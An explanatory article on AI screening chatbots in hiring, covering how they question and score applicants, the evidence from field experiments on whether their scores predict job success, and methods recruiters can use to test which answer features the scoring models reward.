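# How recruiters can check what an AI screening chatbot rewards

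## What does an AI screener do before a recruiter sees an applicant?

An AI screener questions job applicants or reads the materials they submit, then scores each applicant before a recruiter decides whom to take further. Most current screeners run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write replies to the text it is given. Screening happens at the start of hiring, when a recruiter would otherwise skim a résumé or hold a short phone call. The screener usually connects to the applicant tracking system, the database where an employer keeps its applications.

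Some applicants type answers to an AI screener in a chat window, some talk to a synthetic voice, and some record video answers to questions on a screen. The format often depends on the job. SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, reports in a July 2026 market overview that the vendor Tenzo AI recommends a phone call for nurses, machinists and truck drivers, who are more likely to pick up a phone than to click through to a video screening.

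AI screeners that look alike may collect applicants' answers, score them, or do both. At the staffing firm PSG, a voice agent held the interviews and recruiters judged them, while the hiring platform micro1 has its system do both. *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (Liu, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) treats "information collection and assessment" as one phase of hiring and "algorithmic decision support" as another. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) makes finer distinctions, between extraction, filtering, ranking, judgment and action. It warns that combining them all into one "AI match score" makes systems hard to compare and easy to oversell. Recruiters need to distinguish collecting from scoring because rescoring a transcript won't help if the screener never asked about something.

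### How common they are

Most of the figures in circulation come from Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, including a voice interviewer, and so has an interest in the trend. Press accounts give both 54% and 63% for the share of job seekers who have had an AI interview. The 54% comes from Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) and the 63% from its *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (May 2026), each based on 1,200 American job seekers. The 2026 survey covered 2,950 people in five countries, and Entrepreneur's *Job-Seekers Are Facing a ‘Jarring’ New Interview Experience* wrongly applies the 63% to all of them. The share was lower in Germany, at 57%, according to Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring* (2026), and in the UK, at 47%, according to HR Grapevine's *'Making a bad system worse'* (2026). Greenhouse also calls the 63% a rise of 13 points in six months, which implies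 a starting point of 50% rather than 54%, and doesn't explain the mismatch.

In the autumn, Greenhouse asked more narrowly whether job seekers had taken an AI-led interview in the past year. About 48% had, according to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026), though the article doesn't make clear whether the figure covers all five countries. TechRadar's *Neither side thinks hiring is working* gives 42% for the UK and Ireland.

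Greenhouse polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the same five countries. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports that 52% already used structured AI interviews and 73% used them or planned to within a year. The 41% figure in some press coverage includes only the 500 respondents in the UK and Ireland, as TechCentral.ie's *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* shows. A year earlier, TestGorilla, which sells pre-employment tests, found that 21% of US organisations used generative AI for at least initial interviews, as reported in McKelvey Connect's *Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (2025). The samples and wording differ too much to treat the gap between 21% and 52% as a year's growth.

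Percentages of employers are also a poor measure of application volume. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Taking Over This Crucial Part of the Recruiting Process* reports that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase receives about 1.5 million applications a year, citing what its chief people officer, L.J. Brock, told Business Insider. That figure counts applications, not conversations with Coinbase's AI interviewer, Milo. Milo handles roles below director level, and Coinbase has hired more than 240 people whom Milo filtered first.

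### From job description to questions

Suppose Rosa applies for a customer-service job at a kitchen-appliance shop. Before she starts the screening, the employer has given the screener a job description. In Amazon's Connect Talent, which launched in September, a series of models standardises the description, identifies the "competencies" the job requires, and writes behavioural questions to test for them, according to a USA TODAY report carried by Money Talks News. Kate Totaro, who leads the product, says guardrails keep the system from testing irrelevant skills, such as physical strength for a customer-service role.

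The rubric is the written list of criteria, with a description of each level. Rosa's might have three criteria: solving the customer's problem, staying calm with an angry customer, and explaining things clearly. Each is scored from 1 to 5, with a sentence or two describing a 1 and a 5. The recruiter normally sees the questions and the names of the criteria, and may have chosen them. At HireVue, one of the largest vendors, the employer decides which questions to ask. Recruiters normally don't see the full instructions that the vendor sends to the model with the rubric, or find out why the model drew these three criteria from the job description rather than others.

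Rosa may be screened out on her résumé before the chatbot asks her anything. Workable (2026), another vendor, reports that its recruiting agent has evaluated 1.2 million applications since May and picked out more than 350,000 people to contact. It judged the other 850,000 or so on their written applications alone. Of the people it contacted, 63% opened the conversation and 77% of those finished it, or about 170,000 people. Workable also says that nearly 200,000 candidates went on to talk with recruiters or hiring managers. That is more than the number who finished, so either some people advanced without finishing an interview or the figures are imprecise. Either way, recruiters meet the candidates who advanced and have little reason to open the other applications.

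### The interview and its follow-up questions

The simplest screeners ask every applicant the same questions, but many newer ones adapt to the applicant. The vendor Joveo, for example, told SHRM that its AI interviewer asks follow-up questions based on the applicant's last answer, rephrases questions that confuse people, and switches languages mid-conversation.

Vendors publish little about how their screeners work. *Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) presents an open-source system that anyone can inspect. It gives a language model two roles. The "interviewer" writes the next question, and the "judge" estimates how likely it is that the applicant's true level on each criterion in the rubric is low, medium or high. The judge starts with a probability of one third for each level, updates these after reading the résumé and after every answer, and writes a short reason for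 each change.

Suppose that after reading Rosa's résumé, the judge gives a probability of 0.30 that her calmness with angry customers is low, 0.50 that it is medium and 0.20 that it is high. In the interview, she says she "dealt with complaints all day". This is vague, so the interviewer asks her to describe one customer who was shouting and what she said first. She says she let him finish, repeated the problem back to him and offered a replacement the same day. The estimate moves to 0.10 low, 0.45 medium and 0.45 high. Stuart and colleagues measure how far an answer shifts the estimate by taking half the sum of the absolute changes, here ½ × (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.25) = 0.25, and averaging that over all the criteria. If the shifts get smaller from one answer to the next, the estimate is settling.

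A follow-up question can also lower an applicant's rating. In one of their examples, an applicant's résumé claimed that he had put a fraud-detection model into use. In the interview he explained that a reorganisation had stopped it from going live, and the judge moved a little probability from a high rating to a medium one. The other evidence still counted in his favour.

The same experiments ran into a problem with reliability, meaning how consistently the same answer gets the same score when it is scored again. Stuart and colleagues first tried a judge that recalculated its probabilities from scratch after every turn. They took 30 anonymised résumés, wrote short interviews to go with them, and inserted turns that should have changed nothing: irrelevant remarks, repetitions, and answers in which the applicant only praised himself. To pass, the judge had to keep every probability within 0.04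 of its earlier value. It passed 2% of the tests with irrelevant remarks, 2% of those with self-praise and none of those with repetition. A second judge, which also received its own previous estimate, passed 98%, 100% and 87% respectively. That is a large improvement, but much of it comes from giving the judge its old number, and a judge that starts with a wrong estimate can repeat it just as consistently.

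For the full trial, the researchers simulated 180 interviews of twelve answers each, with GPT-5 playing the applicant, the interviewer and the judge. The average shift fell from 0.062 after the first answer to 0.021 after the last. The final estimates identified the correct one of six ability profiles in 76.1% of cases, against 16.7% from the résumé alone. The researchers had paired every résumé with all six profiles, so the résumés could do no better than guessing, which makes the 16.7% weaker evidence against résumés than it looks. They call the simulation a coarse indicator, and no real applicants took part.

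In the full trial, the interviewer based its follow-up questions on the résumé, the rubric and the conversation, without seeing the judge's probabilities. In a smaller comparison on 30 profiles, an interviewer that also received those probabilities did about as well, so the researchers kept the simpler version. Withholding the rubric, however, made the questions noticeably less informative.

Adaptive questions make applicants' scores harder to compare. If everyone answers the same questions in the same order, a difference between two scores comes from the answers and noise in the scoring. Suppose a second applicant, Tom, gives a tidy first answer, and the interviewer moves on to ask him about refund software. Rosa got a chance to show that she stays calm and Tom did not, so his estimate on that criterion stays close to the one based on his résumé. A shared rubric puts them on the same scale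 but doesn't give them the same opportunity to produce evidence. The résumé is also an unreliable starting point. In Greenhouse's autumn survey, 62% of American job seekers had tried some tactic to get past screening software, and 40% of those had added skills or keywords they do not have, according to Human Resources Director.

An employer can restore some comparability by asking everyone the same core questions and using follow-ups only to clarify vague answers. The recruiter normally gets each applicant's transcript, but has to compare Rosa's with Tom's to notice what the system asked her and never asked him.

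### From transcript to score

If Rosa speaks her answers, speech-recognition software first turns them into text, and any mistake carries into the later steps. The software could easily garble "I waived the delivery fee," and Rosa could then lose a point for solving the problem. According to Money Talks News, a 2019 investigation found that HireVue's speech recognition disadvantaged non-white and deaf applicants in assessments of spoken English. That finding concerns an earlier generation of the technology. Still, a recruiter who reads the transcript can catch such an error only by listening to a recording, if the system keeps one.

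The scoring model then receives the transcript, the rubric and a set of instructions. The instructions specify the decision format, which is the kind of result the model should give. The model might mark Rosa pass or fail, place her on a level for each criterion, give her a number out of 100, check rubric items one at a time ("did she offer a remedy?"), or judge whether her answer is better than Tom's. The choice matters because a pass or fail doesn't show how close she came, and a comparison with Tom doesn't show whether either of them could do the job.

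A signal is any feature of Rosa's answer that changes the result, whether or not it matters for the job. Her offer of a replacement is a signal that an appliance shop would want the screener to use. The length of her answer, her grammar, or a phrase she borrowed from the job advertisement might also be signals. The recruiter sees the ratings but normally has no list of the signals that affected them.

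Most screeners then combine the ratings into a total. Suppose the employer gives 40% of the weight to solving the problem, 40% to staying calm and 20% to clarity, and Rosa gets 4, 4 and 3. Her total is 3.8. If the system rejects or hides applicants who score below a cutoff of 3.5, she goes through. If the model had given her a 3 for calmness on a second run, her total would have been 3.4, and the recruiter might never have heard of her. Small differences between runs matter most near the cutoff, and a recruiter who sees one total from one run can't tell how easily another run could have changed the outcome.

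### What reaches the recruiter

The recruiter finally opens a score report, which typically contains a total, ratings by criterion, a written justification, and sometimes the transcript. Connect Talent shows assessment scores, transcripts and AI-written summaries without names, according to Money Talks News. Workable says it provides detailed evaluations and transcripts. The justification is usually the easiest part to read, but it may not describe what determined the score.

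It is unclear what kind of result HireVue gives recruiters, because press reports describe it differently. The company's chief evangelist, Dina Taylor, told USA TODAY that the AI would not class any answer as "good" or "bad". She said it shows how candidates did against the job requirements, and a human recruiter always makes the final decision. But Entrepreneur, citing a CNBC report for which Taylor was interviewed, says the voice interviewer HireVue introduced in June gives recruiters a ranked set of candidates. HireVue's *2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026) does not resolve the difference, because it surveys more than 3,100 hiring managers about their use and views of AI rather than specifying what the product does.

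The two accounts can both be true. A system can match each answer to a requirement and sort applicants by how well they match, without labeling any answer good or bad. But to sort them, it needs some quantity that places Rosa above or below Tom, and ranking last out of four hundred can hurt an applicant's chances even if the system never labels anything "bad". A recruiter will learn more by asking a vendor what determines the order than by asking whether the system judges people.

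The order matters because recruiters may not read the lower-scoring applications. Kathleen Creel of the University of Michigan, who has studied racial disparities in AI screening, told USA TODAY she doubts that many do. Greenhouse advises employers to have a recruiter review the scores before anyone advances or gets declined, as Human Resources Director reports, which would bring those applications to a recruiter's attention. With 1.5 million applications a year, it is hard to see who would read them. In Greenhouse's November 2025 survey, 8% of American recruiters said they had no idea what their algorithms prioritise, and only 21% were very confident that their systems were not rejecting qualified people.

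Whether those rejections are mistakes depends on the score's validity, meaning how well it measures or predicts ability to do the job. If the score were valid for Rosa's employer, people who get 3.8 would handle angry customers better than people who get 3.0. Even a detailed product description cannot establish that. Zhao and Wei accept company material as evidence of how a vendor designed its system and how widely customers use it, but not as independent proof that the system works.

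## Does a high score mean a better candidate?

Rosa's 3.8 is a model's judgement of how she talked about an angry customer, and some people describe such moments much better than they handle them. The rubric scores problem-solving, calmness and clear explanation, which all matter in customer service. A recruiter at the appliance shop could agree with every criterion and still not know whether the score reflects how well Rosa would do the job. To find out, someone has to compare candidates' scores with how they perform after they are hired.

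Vendors often offer reassurance rather than evidence that high scorers do better at the job. When HireVue (2026) launched its voice interviewer in June, it said the system could score answers against rubrics "built from thousands of outcome studies". The announcement doesn't name the jobs or outcomes studied, and it includes no figure for how well the interviewer's scores predict anything. Even if a rubric worked well for trained interviewers, a language model may apply a criterion such as "stays calm" differently.

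### What would count as evidence

The easiest check is to compare the model's scores with those of human raters. If experienced recruiters read Rosa's transcript and also give it about 3.8, the model is applying the rubric roughly as they would. But the recruiters and the model may both give too much credit for a well-told story, in which case their scores for Rosa would match and still be wrong.

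Passing a later interview is somewhat stronger evidence if the second interviewer hasn't seen the score, because it's a separate conversation with someone who usually knows the work better. But a candidate can do well in both the chatbot screening and the later interview just by being good at interviews.

Retention, meaning whether a new employee is still there after a month or a year, is measured on the job. Call centres care about it a lot because so many of their workers leave. But it also depends on pay, the commute and other offers, and a mediocre worker with nowhere else to go may stay for years.

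The strongest evidence is job performance, such as the share of complaints Rosa resolves or her supervisor's rating after six months. But employers can observe it only for the people they hire. With a cutoff of 3.5, the appliance shop never learns how the people who scored 3.0 would have done. And if everyone it hires scored between 3.6 and 4.2, even a useful score may look almost unrelated to performance, because their scores differ so little.

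Zhao and Wei similarly warn in their review that better predictions on a company's private records don't prove better hiring or better work. The field experiments that come closest to testing those outcomes are about interviews, not scored résumés.

### An AI interviewer with human scorers

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran an experiment with PSG, the staffing firm whose voice agent holds interviews for recruiters to judge. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. A computer randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to three groups: 40,103 got the AI interviewer, 13,557 got a human recruiter, and 13,396 got a choice between the two.

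The AI and the recruiters worked from the same guide, which listed up to 14 topics. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes, and the AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Afterwards, applicants took a standardised test of English and analytical skills. A human recruiter then reviewed the transcript, the recording and the test results, rated the interview from 1 to 3, and decided whether the applicant was good enough for an offer. The trial's public registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), also describes a recruiter reviewing the transcript and recording before the decision.

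The voice agent never scored anyone, so the experiment is evidence about using AI to collect answers but not about using it to score them. Chicago Booth, Jabarian's business school, describes the agents as better than humans at "detecting hiring-relevant signals". That phrase could suggest that the agents did the scoring, but the school also makes clear that humans assessed every applicant.

Applicants did better with the AI interviewer on all three main outcomes:

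| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% (1,179) | 9.73% (3,904) | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% (763) | 6.62% (2,653) | 18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% (626) | 5.42% (2,172) | 17% |

Each percentage is a share of all the applications in that group. In absolute terms, the increases are smaller than the relative figures make them sound. The AI interviewer led to about ten more offers and eight more people in work a month later for every 1,000 applications. With samples this large, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

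More of the people who spoke to the AI were still in the job after a month because more of them started it, not because starters stayed longer. In both groups, 82% of starters were still there after a month (the last row of the table divided by the one above it).

The share of offers that led to someone starting work rose from about 65% to 68%. If recruiters had made the extra offers just by lowering their standards, that share should have fallen. The rise is evidence that they didn't, although starting work also depends on medical checks and on turning up for training.

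Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected better information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. The AI's interviews also had more of the features associated with job offers in the human-led interviews, such as more exchanges between applicant and interviewer. But that comparison counts whatever PSG's recruiters already rewarded as good information. It doesn't show that those features make someone better at a call-centre job.

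Part of the result may have another explanation. Recruiters judged both their own interviews and the AI's, but they had never spoken to the applicants the AI interviewed. So the experiment changed both who asked the questions and whether the judge had spoken to the applicant. Among people who applied in person, recruiters gave the AI's interviews an average of 2.01 out of 3 and their own 1.90. The whole difference came from the AI's interviews getting more 2s and fewer 1s.

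Those higher ratings did not fully translate into offers, because recruiters gave ratings less weight when the AI had held the interview. Jabarian and Henkel estimated the weights for the in-person applicants, measuring each score in standard deviations, a unit based on how spread out the scores are. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a 10.0 percentage point higher chance of an offer when a recruiter had held the interview, and 7.1 points when the AI had. For the English test, the figure rose from 11.5 points to 13.7, though the evidence for that change is weaker. The analytical test counted for much less in both groups. The shift away from interview ratings was strongest among recruiters who had told the researchers that they valued interviews above tests.

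PSG's results therefore depended partly on a test that many employers don't use. An appliance shop that copied the AI interviewer without the English test would be running a different process.

An employer would also need time to review the interviews. The news site Inc. Russia reports that recruiters in the experiment took twice as long to review AI-led interviews. This is plausible, since a recruiter who held the interview already knows what the applicant said. An employer that skips the review to save time loses the human scoring that the experiment's results depend on.

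The July revision of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) still reports 12% more offers, along with more job starts and higher retention. It adds that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. This extends the evidence to job performance, but shows only that AI interviewing did no visible harm there. The revision also puts more weight on consistency. The AI's interviews followed a more uniform structure while still responding to individual applicants, so less depended on which of PSG's many recruiters an applicant got.

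PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish, and the researchers registered the trial before it began. The paper discloses that on 1 August 2025, after completing the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post as PSG's Chief AI Economist and began a renewed five-year research partnership. These ties are a reason to want the same experiment repeated at a firm without them, though they don't undo the random assignment.

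### An AI that also scores

At the hiring platform micro1, an AI conducts and scores interviews. Aka, Palikot and colleagues tested this system in two field experiments, reported in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025). Two of the four authors, Ali Ansari and Nima Yazdani, are affiliated with both micro1 and a university.

The interview takes 30 to 40 minutes, adapts to the applicant's answers, and includes a short coding task for technical jobs. A language model then rates each skill as Not Familiar, Junior, Mid-level or Senior. The recruiter receives these ratings, an overall score out of 100, an automated proctoring score, and a link to the video and transcript. Recruiters typically did not open the link, so they relied on the ratings. The researchers could not see the instructions that micro1 gives the model.

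For the first experiment, micro1 advertised four junior technical jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview. The 1,108 who completed it were randomly assigned to one of two groups of recruiters. One group saw each applicant's résumé and a score based on its keywords. The other also saw the AI's report. Together, the groups shortlisted 140 people. A hiring manager who knew nothing about the experiment then interviewed them and passed or failed each one.

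The manager passed 46% of the people shortlisted with the report and 29% of those shortlisted without it. These figures count anyone who didn't turn up as a fail. The difference is 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5. The standard error is the typical amount by which chance shifts an estimate, and it gives a rough 95% range of 1 to 34 points here. The report probably helped, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether it helped a little or a lot.

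Recruiters without the report picked applicants whose résumé scores averaged 92, near the top of the scale. Recruiters with the report picked applicants whose scores averaged about 5.6 points lower, but they chose roughly twice as many people whom the AI had rated at least Mid-level on every skill. The manager hadn't seen those ratings, so the higher pass rate suggests that the ratings contained real information about the applicants that the résumés lacked.

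The experiment can't show whether the AI beats a human interviewer, because the recruiters in the comparison group had only résumés to go on. A recruiter who talked to each applicant for half an hour might have chosen at least as well.

The second experiment came closer to ordinary hiring. An advertisement for a junior front-end engineer, someone who builds the visible parts of websites, drew 34,493 applicants. Of these, 25,536 were randomly chosen to be invited to the AI interview, while the résumés of the other 8,957 went straight to a recruiter. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. Nineteen of the 35 from the AI group passed the final interview, compared with twelve of the 35 from the other group.

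That difference of 20 percentage points amounts to only seven people. The standard error is 11.8 points, so the rough 95% range runs from 3 points in the other applicants' favour to 43 in the AI group's favour. Adjusting for applicants' characteristics raises the estimate to 26.2 points and makes chance a less likely explanation. The AI group also contained far more applicants, and a recruiter who chooses from a larger pool may find better people whatever the method. Pool size alone produced a gap of 4.5 points in one simulation by Aka and colleagues and no gap in another.

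This experiment's samples are also too small to separate the effect of what recruiters read in the AI report from the effect of who was willing to sit through the interview. If the people who finished were keener on the job, that might have helped them with the hiring manager.

### How good are the ratings themselves?

Aka and colleagues checked the AI's skill ratings directly by hiring an independent senior developer to read transcripts of 60 interviews without seeing the scores. For each of three skills, the developer judged whether the applicant had shown any proficiency. The AI and the developer agreed on 173 of 180 judgements, or 96.1%. The developer was harsher in the other seven.

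The agreement is impressive, but the question was easy. It is much easier to tell whether someone knows any JavaScript than whether they are Junior or Mid-level. The distinction between Junior and Mid-level mattered most for applicants. To earn a "pass" label in the second experiment, they had to reach at least Mid-level on all three skills and meet requirements for experience, soft skills and proctoring. Only 287 of the about 6,400 people who finished the interview received the label. A recruiter can't tell from the expert check whether the model separated Junior from Mid-level applicants correctly.

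It does support a more modest use, which is checking the skills people claim on their résumés. About 21% of the people who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill on their résumé that the AI then rated Not Familiar. An audit of 720 earlier applicants found almost the same rate. If the developer's judgements are a fair guide, the AI can catch many empty claims. Some of these people may still have frozen or misunderstood the questions, which a recruiter could find out by reading the transcript.

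The researchers also asked how well the ratings predict the result of the final interview. They used records of 4,372 earlier applicants for 183 roles to train two statistical models, then tested both on applicants who were not in the training data. One model used ordinary information, such as the résumé score, and the other also used the AI's ratings. They measured accuracy with the AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the probability that a model gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen applicant who passed than to a randomly chosen applicant who failed, with ties counting as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

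Adding the AI's ratings raised the model's AUC from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior roles and from 0.78 to 0.86 for other roles. For junior roles, this means the model ordered 79 pairs of candidates in 100 correctly, up from 62. Aka and colleagues conclude that an AI interview adds the most information when the résumé contains the least, as it does for people with short careers.

These gains may be somewhat overstated. Everyone in the records had already impressed a recruiter who could see the AI's report, so the figures don't apply to the whole pool of applicants. Some recruiters may also have passed the AI's findings on to the hiring manager, in which case part of the gain would reflect the ratings' influence on the manager. The first experiment ruled that out by withholding the findings from the manager. Among its 140 finalists, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.73. That gain is smaller and the sample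 is small, but the experiment is probably the cleaner test of the two.

### Who never gets a score

About 75% of the applicants micro1 invited did not complete the interview. Recruiters in the second experiment could still shortlist them but in practice did not consider them, so whether the AI scores fairly hardly mattered for these applicants.

Applicants who dropped out looked much like those who finished. Résumé quality, education, experience and gender together explain less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Women were about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out. Once the researchers accounted for such characteristics, applicants' predicted chance of passing the AI interview made no clear difference to whether they dropped out.

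Aka and colleagues suspect that motivation mattered more. Five months later, they looked up 3,641 applicants on LinkedIn. Of those who didn't finish the interview, 16% listed a new job, compared with 21% of those who finished and failed it. The people who finished may have been looking harder for work. Others may have dropped out because they already had a good job or another offer, and such people could well be strong candidates. The data don't show which explanation is right.

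Aka and colleagues summarise an experiment from *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) that randomly assigned about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs to a recorded interview for AI to evaluate, a live online interview, or no interview. Requiring the recorded interview cut the share who continued their application by about 53%. The most qualified applicants and women were the most likely to be put off.

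The 53% is an effect measured relative to other applicants, while micro1's 75% is the share who didn't finish, some of whom would have dropped out of any process. Avery and colleagues also studied a different kind of interview, in which applicants recorded answers without an interviewer, whereas micro1's AI holds a conversation. Even so, an employer can't assume that the people who leave are the ones it would have rejected.

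At PSG, most applicants seemed comfortable with the AI. Among those who made a choice, 78% picked it over a human recruiter, perhaps partly because it could talk to them sooner. But the people who chose a human did better on the later tests, averaging 3.37 out of 6 in English, compared with 3.14 for those who chose the AI. Only about 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to a machine. Another 7% ended because of technical failures, which had nothing to do with the applicant's ability or motivation.

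Survey estimates of how many job seekers avoid AI interviews vary widely with the question asked. Black Enterprise's *24% Of AI-Generated Job Interviews Go Down After-Hours* (2026) reports that 38% of US job seekers in Greenhouse's 2026 survey said they had withdrawn from a hiring process because it included an AI interview. In the UK and Ireland, TechCentral.ie reports, only 8% said they would refuse one outright. Someone who avoids one AI interview may still accept another if the job is good enough.

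Timing and length probably matter too. Workable's figures imply that about 49% of the people its agent contacted finished the conversation, nearly twice micro1's rate. But Workable's agent had already selected those people, while micro1 asked everyone for 30 to 40 minutes at the start. Workable also says only 222 candidates asked for a human instead. Its chief revenue officer, Sarfraz Ali, warned against reading this as a preference for machines, because the alternative had been to fill in a form, wait and usually get no reply.

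Aka and colleagues calculate that applicants in the second experiment spent about 4,170 hours in AI interviews, while recruiters saved about 78 hours compared with a standard screening routine. Applicants therefore spent roughly 53 hours for each hour a recruiter saved. An employer that doesn't also count the applicants who left sees only the time saved.

### From the score to the job

Machine scoring of interviews is older than today's language models. Aka and colleagues cite Naim and colleagues (2016) and Hickman and colleagues (2022), who analysed people's words and non-verbal cues in automated video interviews. Their work suggested that machines could score interviews about as reliably as human raters. Reliability is necessary, but a model that gives Rosa 3.8 every time may still be measuring her eloquence rather than her suitability for the job.

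In a newer and more direct comparison of people and machines, Avery and colleagues had AI and professional recruiters evaluate the same recorded answers. Any disagreement must therefore come from the judging, not from differences between applicants' interviews. To learn which judge was right, a researcher would also need to know how the applicants later did at work.

Vendors can also point to decades of research in which structured interviews, where everyone answers planned, job-related questions, predicted job performance better than résumés or casual conversation. That research is a good reason to structure an interview, but it mostly covers interviews that people conducted and scored. How well an interview predicts performance depends on the scoring as much as on the questions.

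Neither of the two large field experiments measured whether an applicant with a 4 from an AI screener does better work than one with a 3. Jabarian and Henkel followed people into their jobs, but the AI had not scored them. Aka and colleagues had AI scores but no measure of how anyone performed after being hired.

An employer could test whether high scorers make better employees by having the AI score every applicant, hiding the scores from whoever makes the hiring decisions, and comparing the scores with new employees' performance six months later. Suppose the appliance shop's parent company did this with 400 new employees. If those who scored above 3.5 resolved 80% of complaints and those below resolved 79%, the cutoff would reject people with almost no improvement in complaint resolution. If the figures were 80% and 60%, the cutoff would be useful. The company would also have to check that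 the two groups had dealt with similar complaints and that low scorers had a fair chance of being hired.

A shop that hires six people a year can't learn much this way and has to rely on evidence from elsewhere. It can still ask the vendor for the results that support the claim "validated": which job they came from, whether the outcome was job performance or just another interview, and how many people the study followed. It should also ask whether the study tested the same scoring model that is now scoring Rosa, because a vendor can replace the model without changing any of the criteria on the recruiter's screen.

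## How can a recruiter test which signals a model rewards?

A recruiter can find out what raises or lowers a score by writing answers that differ in known ways, putting them through the screener and comparing the scores. The recruiter doesn't need to see the vendor's instructions or the inside of the model. Because the test uses written answers rather than data on employees, it works even for a shop that hires six people a year, which will never have enough employees to learn whether high scorers do better work.

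Personnel psychologists have long used a similar method, called policy capturing, on recruiters. They collect one person's judgements of many applicants and estimate statistically how much weight each piece of information carried. *The Employee Selection Interview* (Graves and Karren, 1996) describes a study of 29 recruiters at a large service company who judged applicants for the same customer-service job. The recruiters used five criteria in 13 different ways, and the share of applicants they recommended ranged from 6% to 56%. Each recruiter also ranked the five criteria by importance. Some recruiters' judgements contradicted their own rankings, and these recruiters were the least effective in the study. A vendor's stated criteria could be wrong in the same way, so they are worth checking against the chatbot's actual judgements.

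### Getting access

Recruiters can best run these tests in a vendor's test environment, a copy of the screener that scores made-up applicants without affecting real ones. All the tests described here work there, provided the copy has the same model, instructions, rubric and cutoff as the live system. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system rather than of the language model alone. A recruiter who pastes answers into a public chatbot is therefore testing a different system, even if the vendor uses the same model.

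A vendor without a test environment may agree to rescore stored transcripts. Rescoring unchanged transcripts is enough to measure reliability. If the vendor also accepts edited copies, the recruiter can run the other tests. Real transcripts contain personal data, so the employer should remove names and check that it is allowed to reuse the transcripts.

Otherwise, testers can apply through the public page, with the vendor's agreement. This tests the whole process, including speech recognition and follow-up questions, but it is slow. If each interview takes 30 to 40 minutes, as at micro1, 60 pairs of applicants take 60 to 80 hours. An adaptive interviewer may also ask the two members of a pair different questions, in which case a difference in their scores could have more than one cause.

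### Deciding what should count

Before writing any answers, the recruiter lists the features that should change a score and those that should not. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, formalize this for résumés by dividing applicants' attributes into those that are relevant to a particular job and those that are not. If Rosa has every relevant attribute that Tom has and at least one more, a valid screener should prefer Rosa. If their relevant attributes are identical, it should treat them as equal, whatever their names or hobbies. The rules don't cover cases where Rosa is better at one thing and Tom at another. This makes them easier to apply, because the recruiter only needs cases that nobody would dispute.

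Interview answers are harder to sort this way. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a paper on automated job interviews, points out that clear communication may be one of the things an employer is assessing. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) makes a similar point about writing quality, which belongs in a test of writing or language proficiency but can distort a score meant for another skill. Rosa's rubric gives clarity 20% of the weight. A muddled version of her answer should therefore lose points for clarity but keep its points for calmness, so the list has to be organized by criterion.

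The recruiter will remain unsure whether some features, such as length or a hesitant tone, are relevant. They should still write down a view of each one before seeing any scores, because afterwards it is too easy to decide that whatever the model rewarded was relevant.

### Writing the test answers and checking them

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, show how to build pairs of interview answers. They collected 100 interview questions in ten categories and wrote a competent answer to each. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the answer with hedges, such as "I think" and "perhaps", while keeping the information the same, and checked the results by hand. (The paper elsewhere describes both versions as human-generated, so it's unclear how much of the wording came from the model.)

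A small rewrite can easily change more than its author intended. Suppose Rosa's confident answer is "I let him finish, repeated the problem back to him and offered a replacement." A careless hedged version would be "I believe I offered a replacement." That makes her sound as if she can't remember, so the evidence has changed and a lower score would be fair. A better version hedges her opinions but not the facts: "I think it probably helps to let people finish, so I did, and then I repeated the problem back to him and offered a replacement."

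*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) automates part of this check for résumés. It describes four kinds of rewrite: wordier text, prose instead of bullet points, AI-polished language, and the jumbled layout that results when software extracts a document's text badly. A rewrite passes only if it keeps the required facts, adds no unsupported skill, doesn't reveal the applicant's intended level, and was produced independently of the scoring system. These checks catch a missing fact much more easily than a change in tone.

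People who know the job should therefore read the pairs without knowing what the recruiter meant to change, and say how the résumés in each pair differ. Roy and colleagues asked 15 experts to check their job descriptions and résumé variants. Average agreement was 81%, so even résumés built to differ in known ways left some room for disagreement. Castleman and colleagues read a sample of 80 résumé pairs and removed four with errors, such as a skill that had changed only in the summary at the top. They also dropped pairs that differed by fewer than 120 characters. These corrections changed no model's result by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking a sample may thus be enough when there are thousands of pairs, but a recruiter with 60 can read them all.

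It also helps to check that the model detects the change. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, changed names and pronouns in real applications for teaching jobs, which included résumés and transcripts of recorded interview answers. They then asked language models to report each applicant's race and gender, and the replies matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time in most cases. Without that check, a finding of no effect could just mean that the models hadn't picked up the names as signs of race or gender.

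### Repeat scoring

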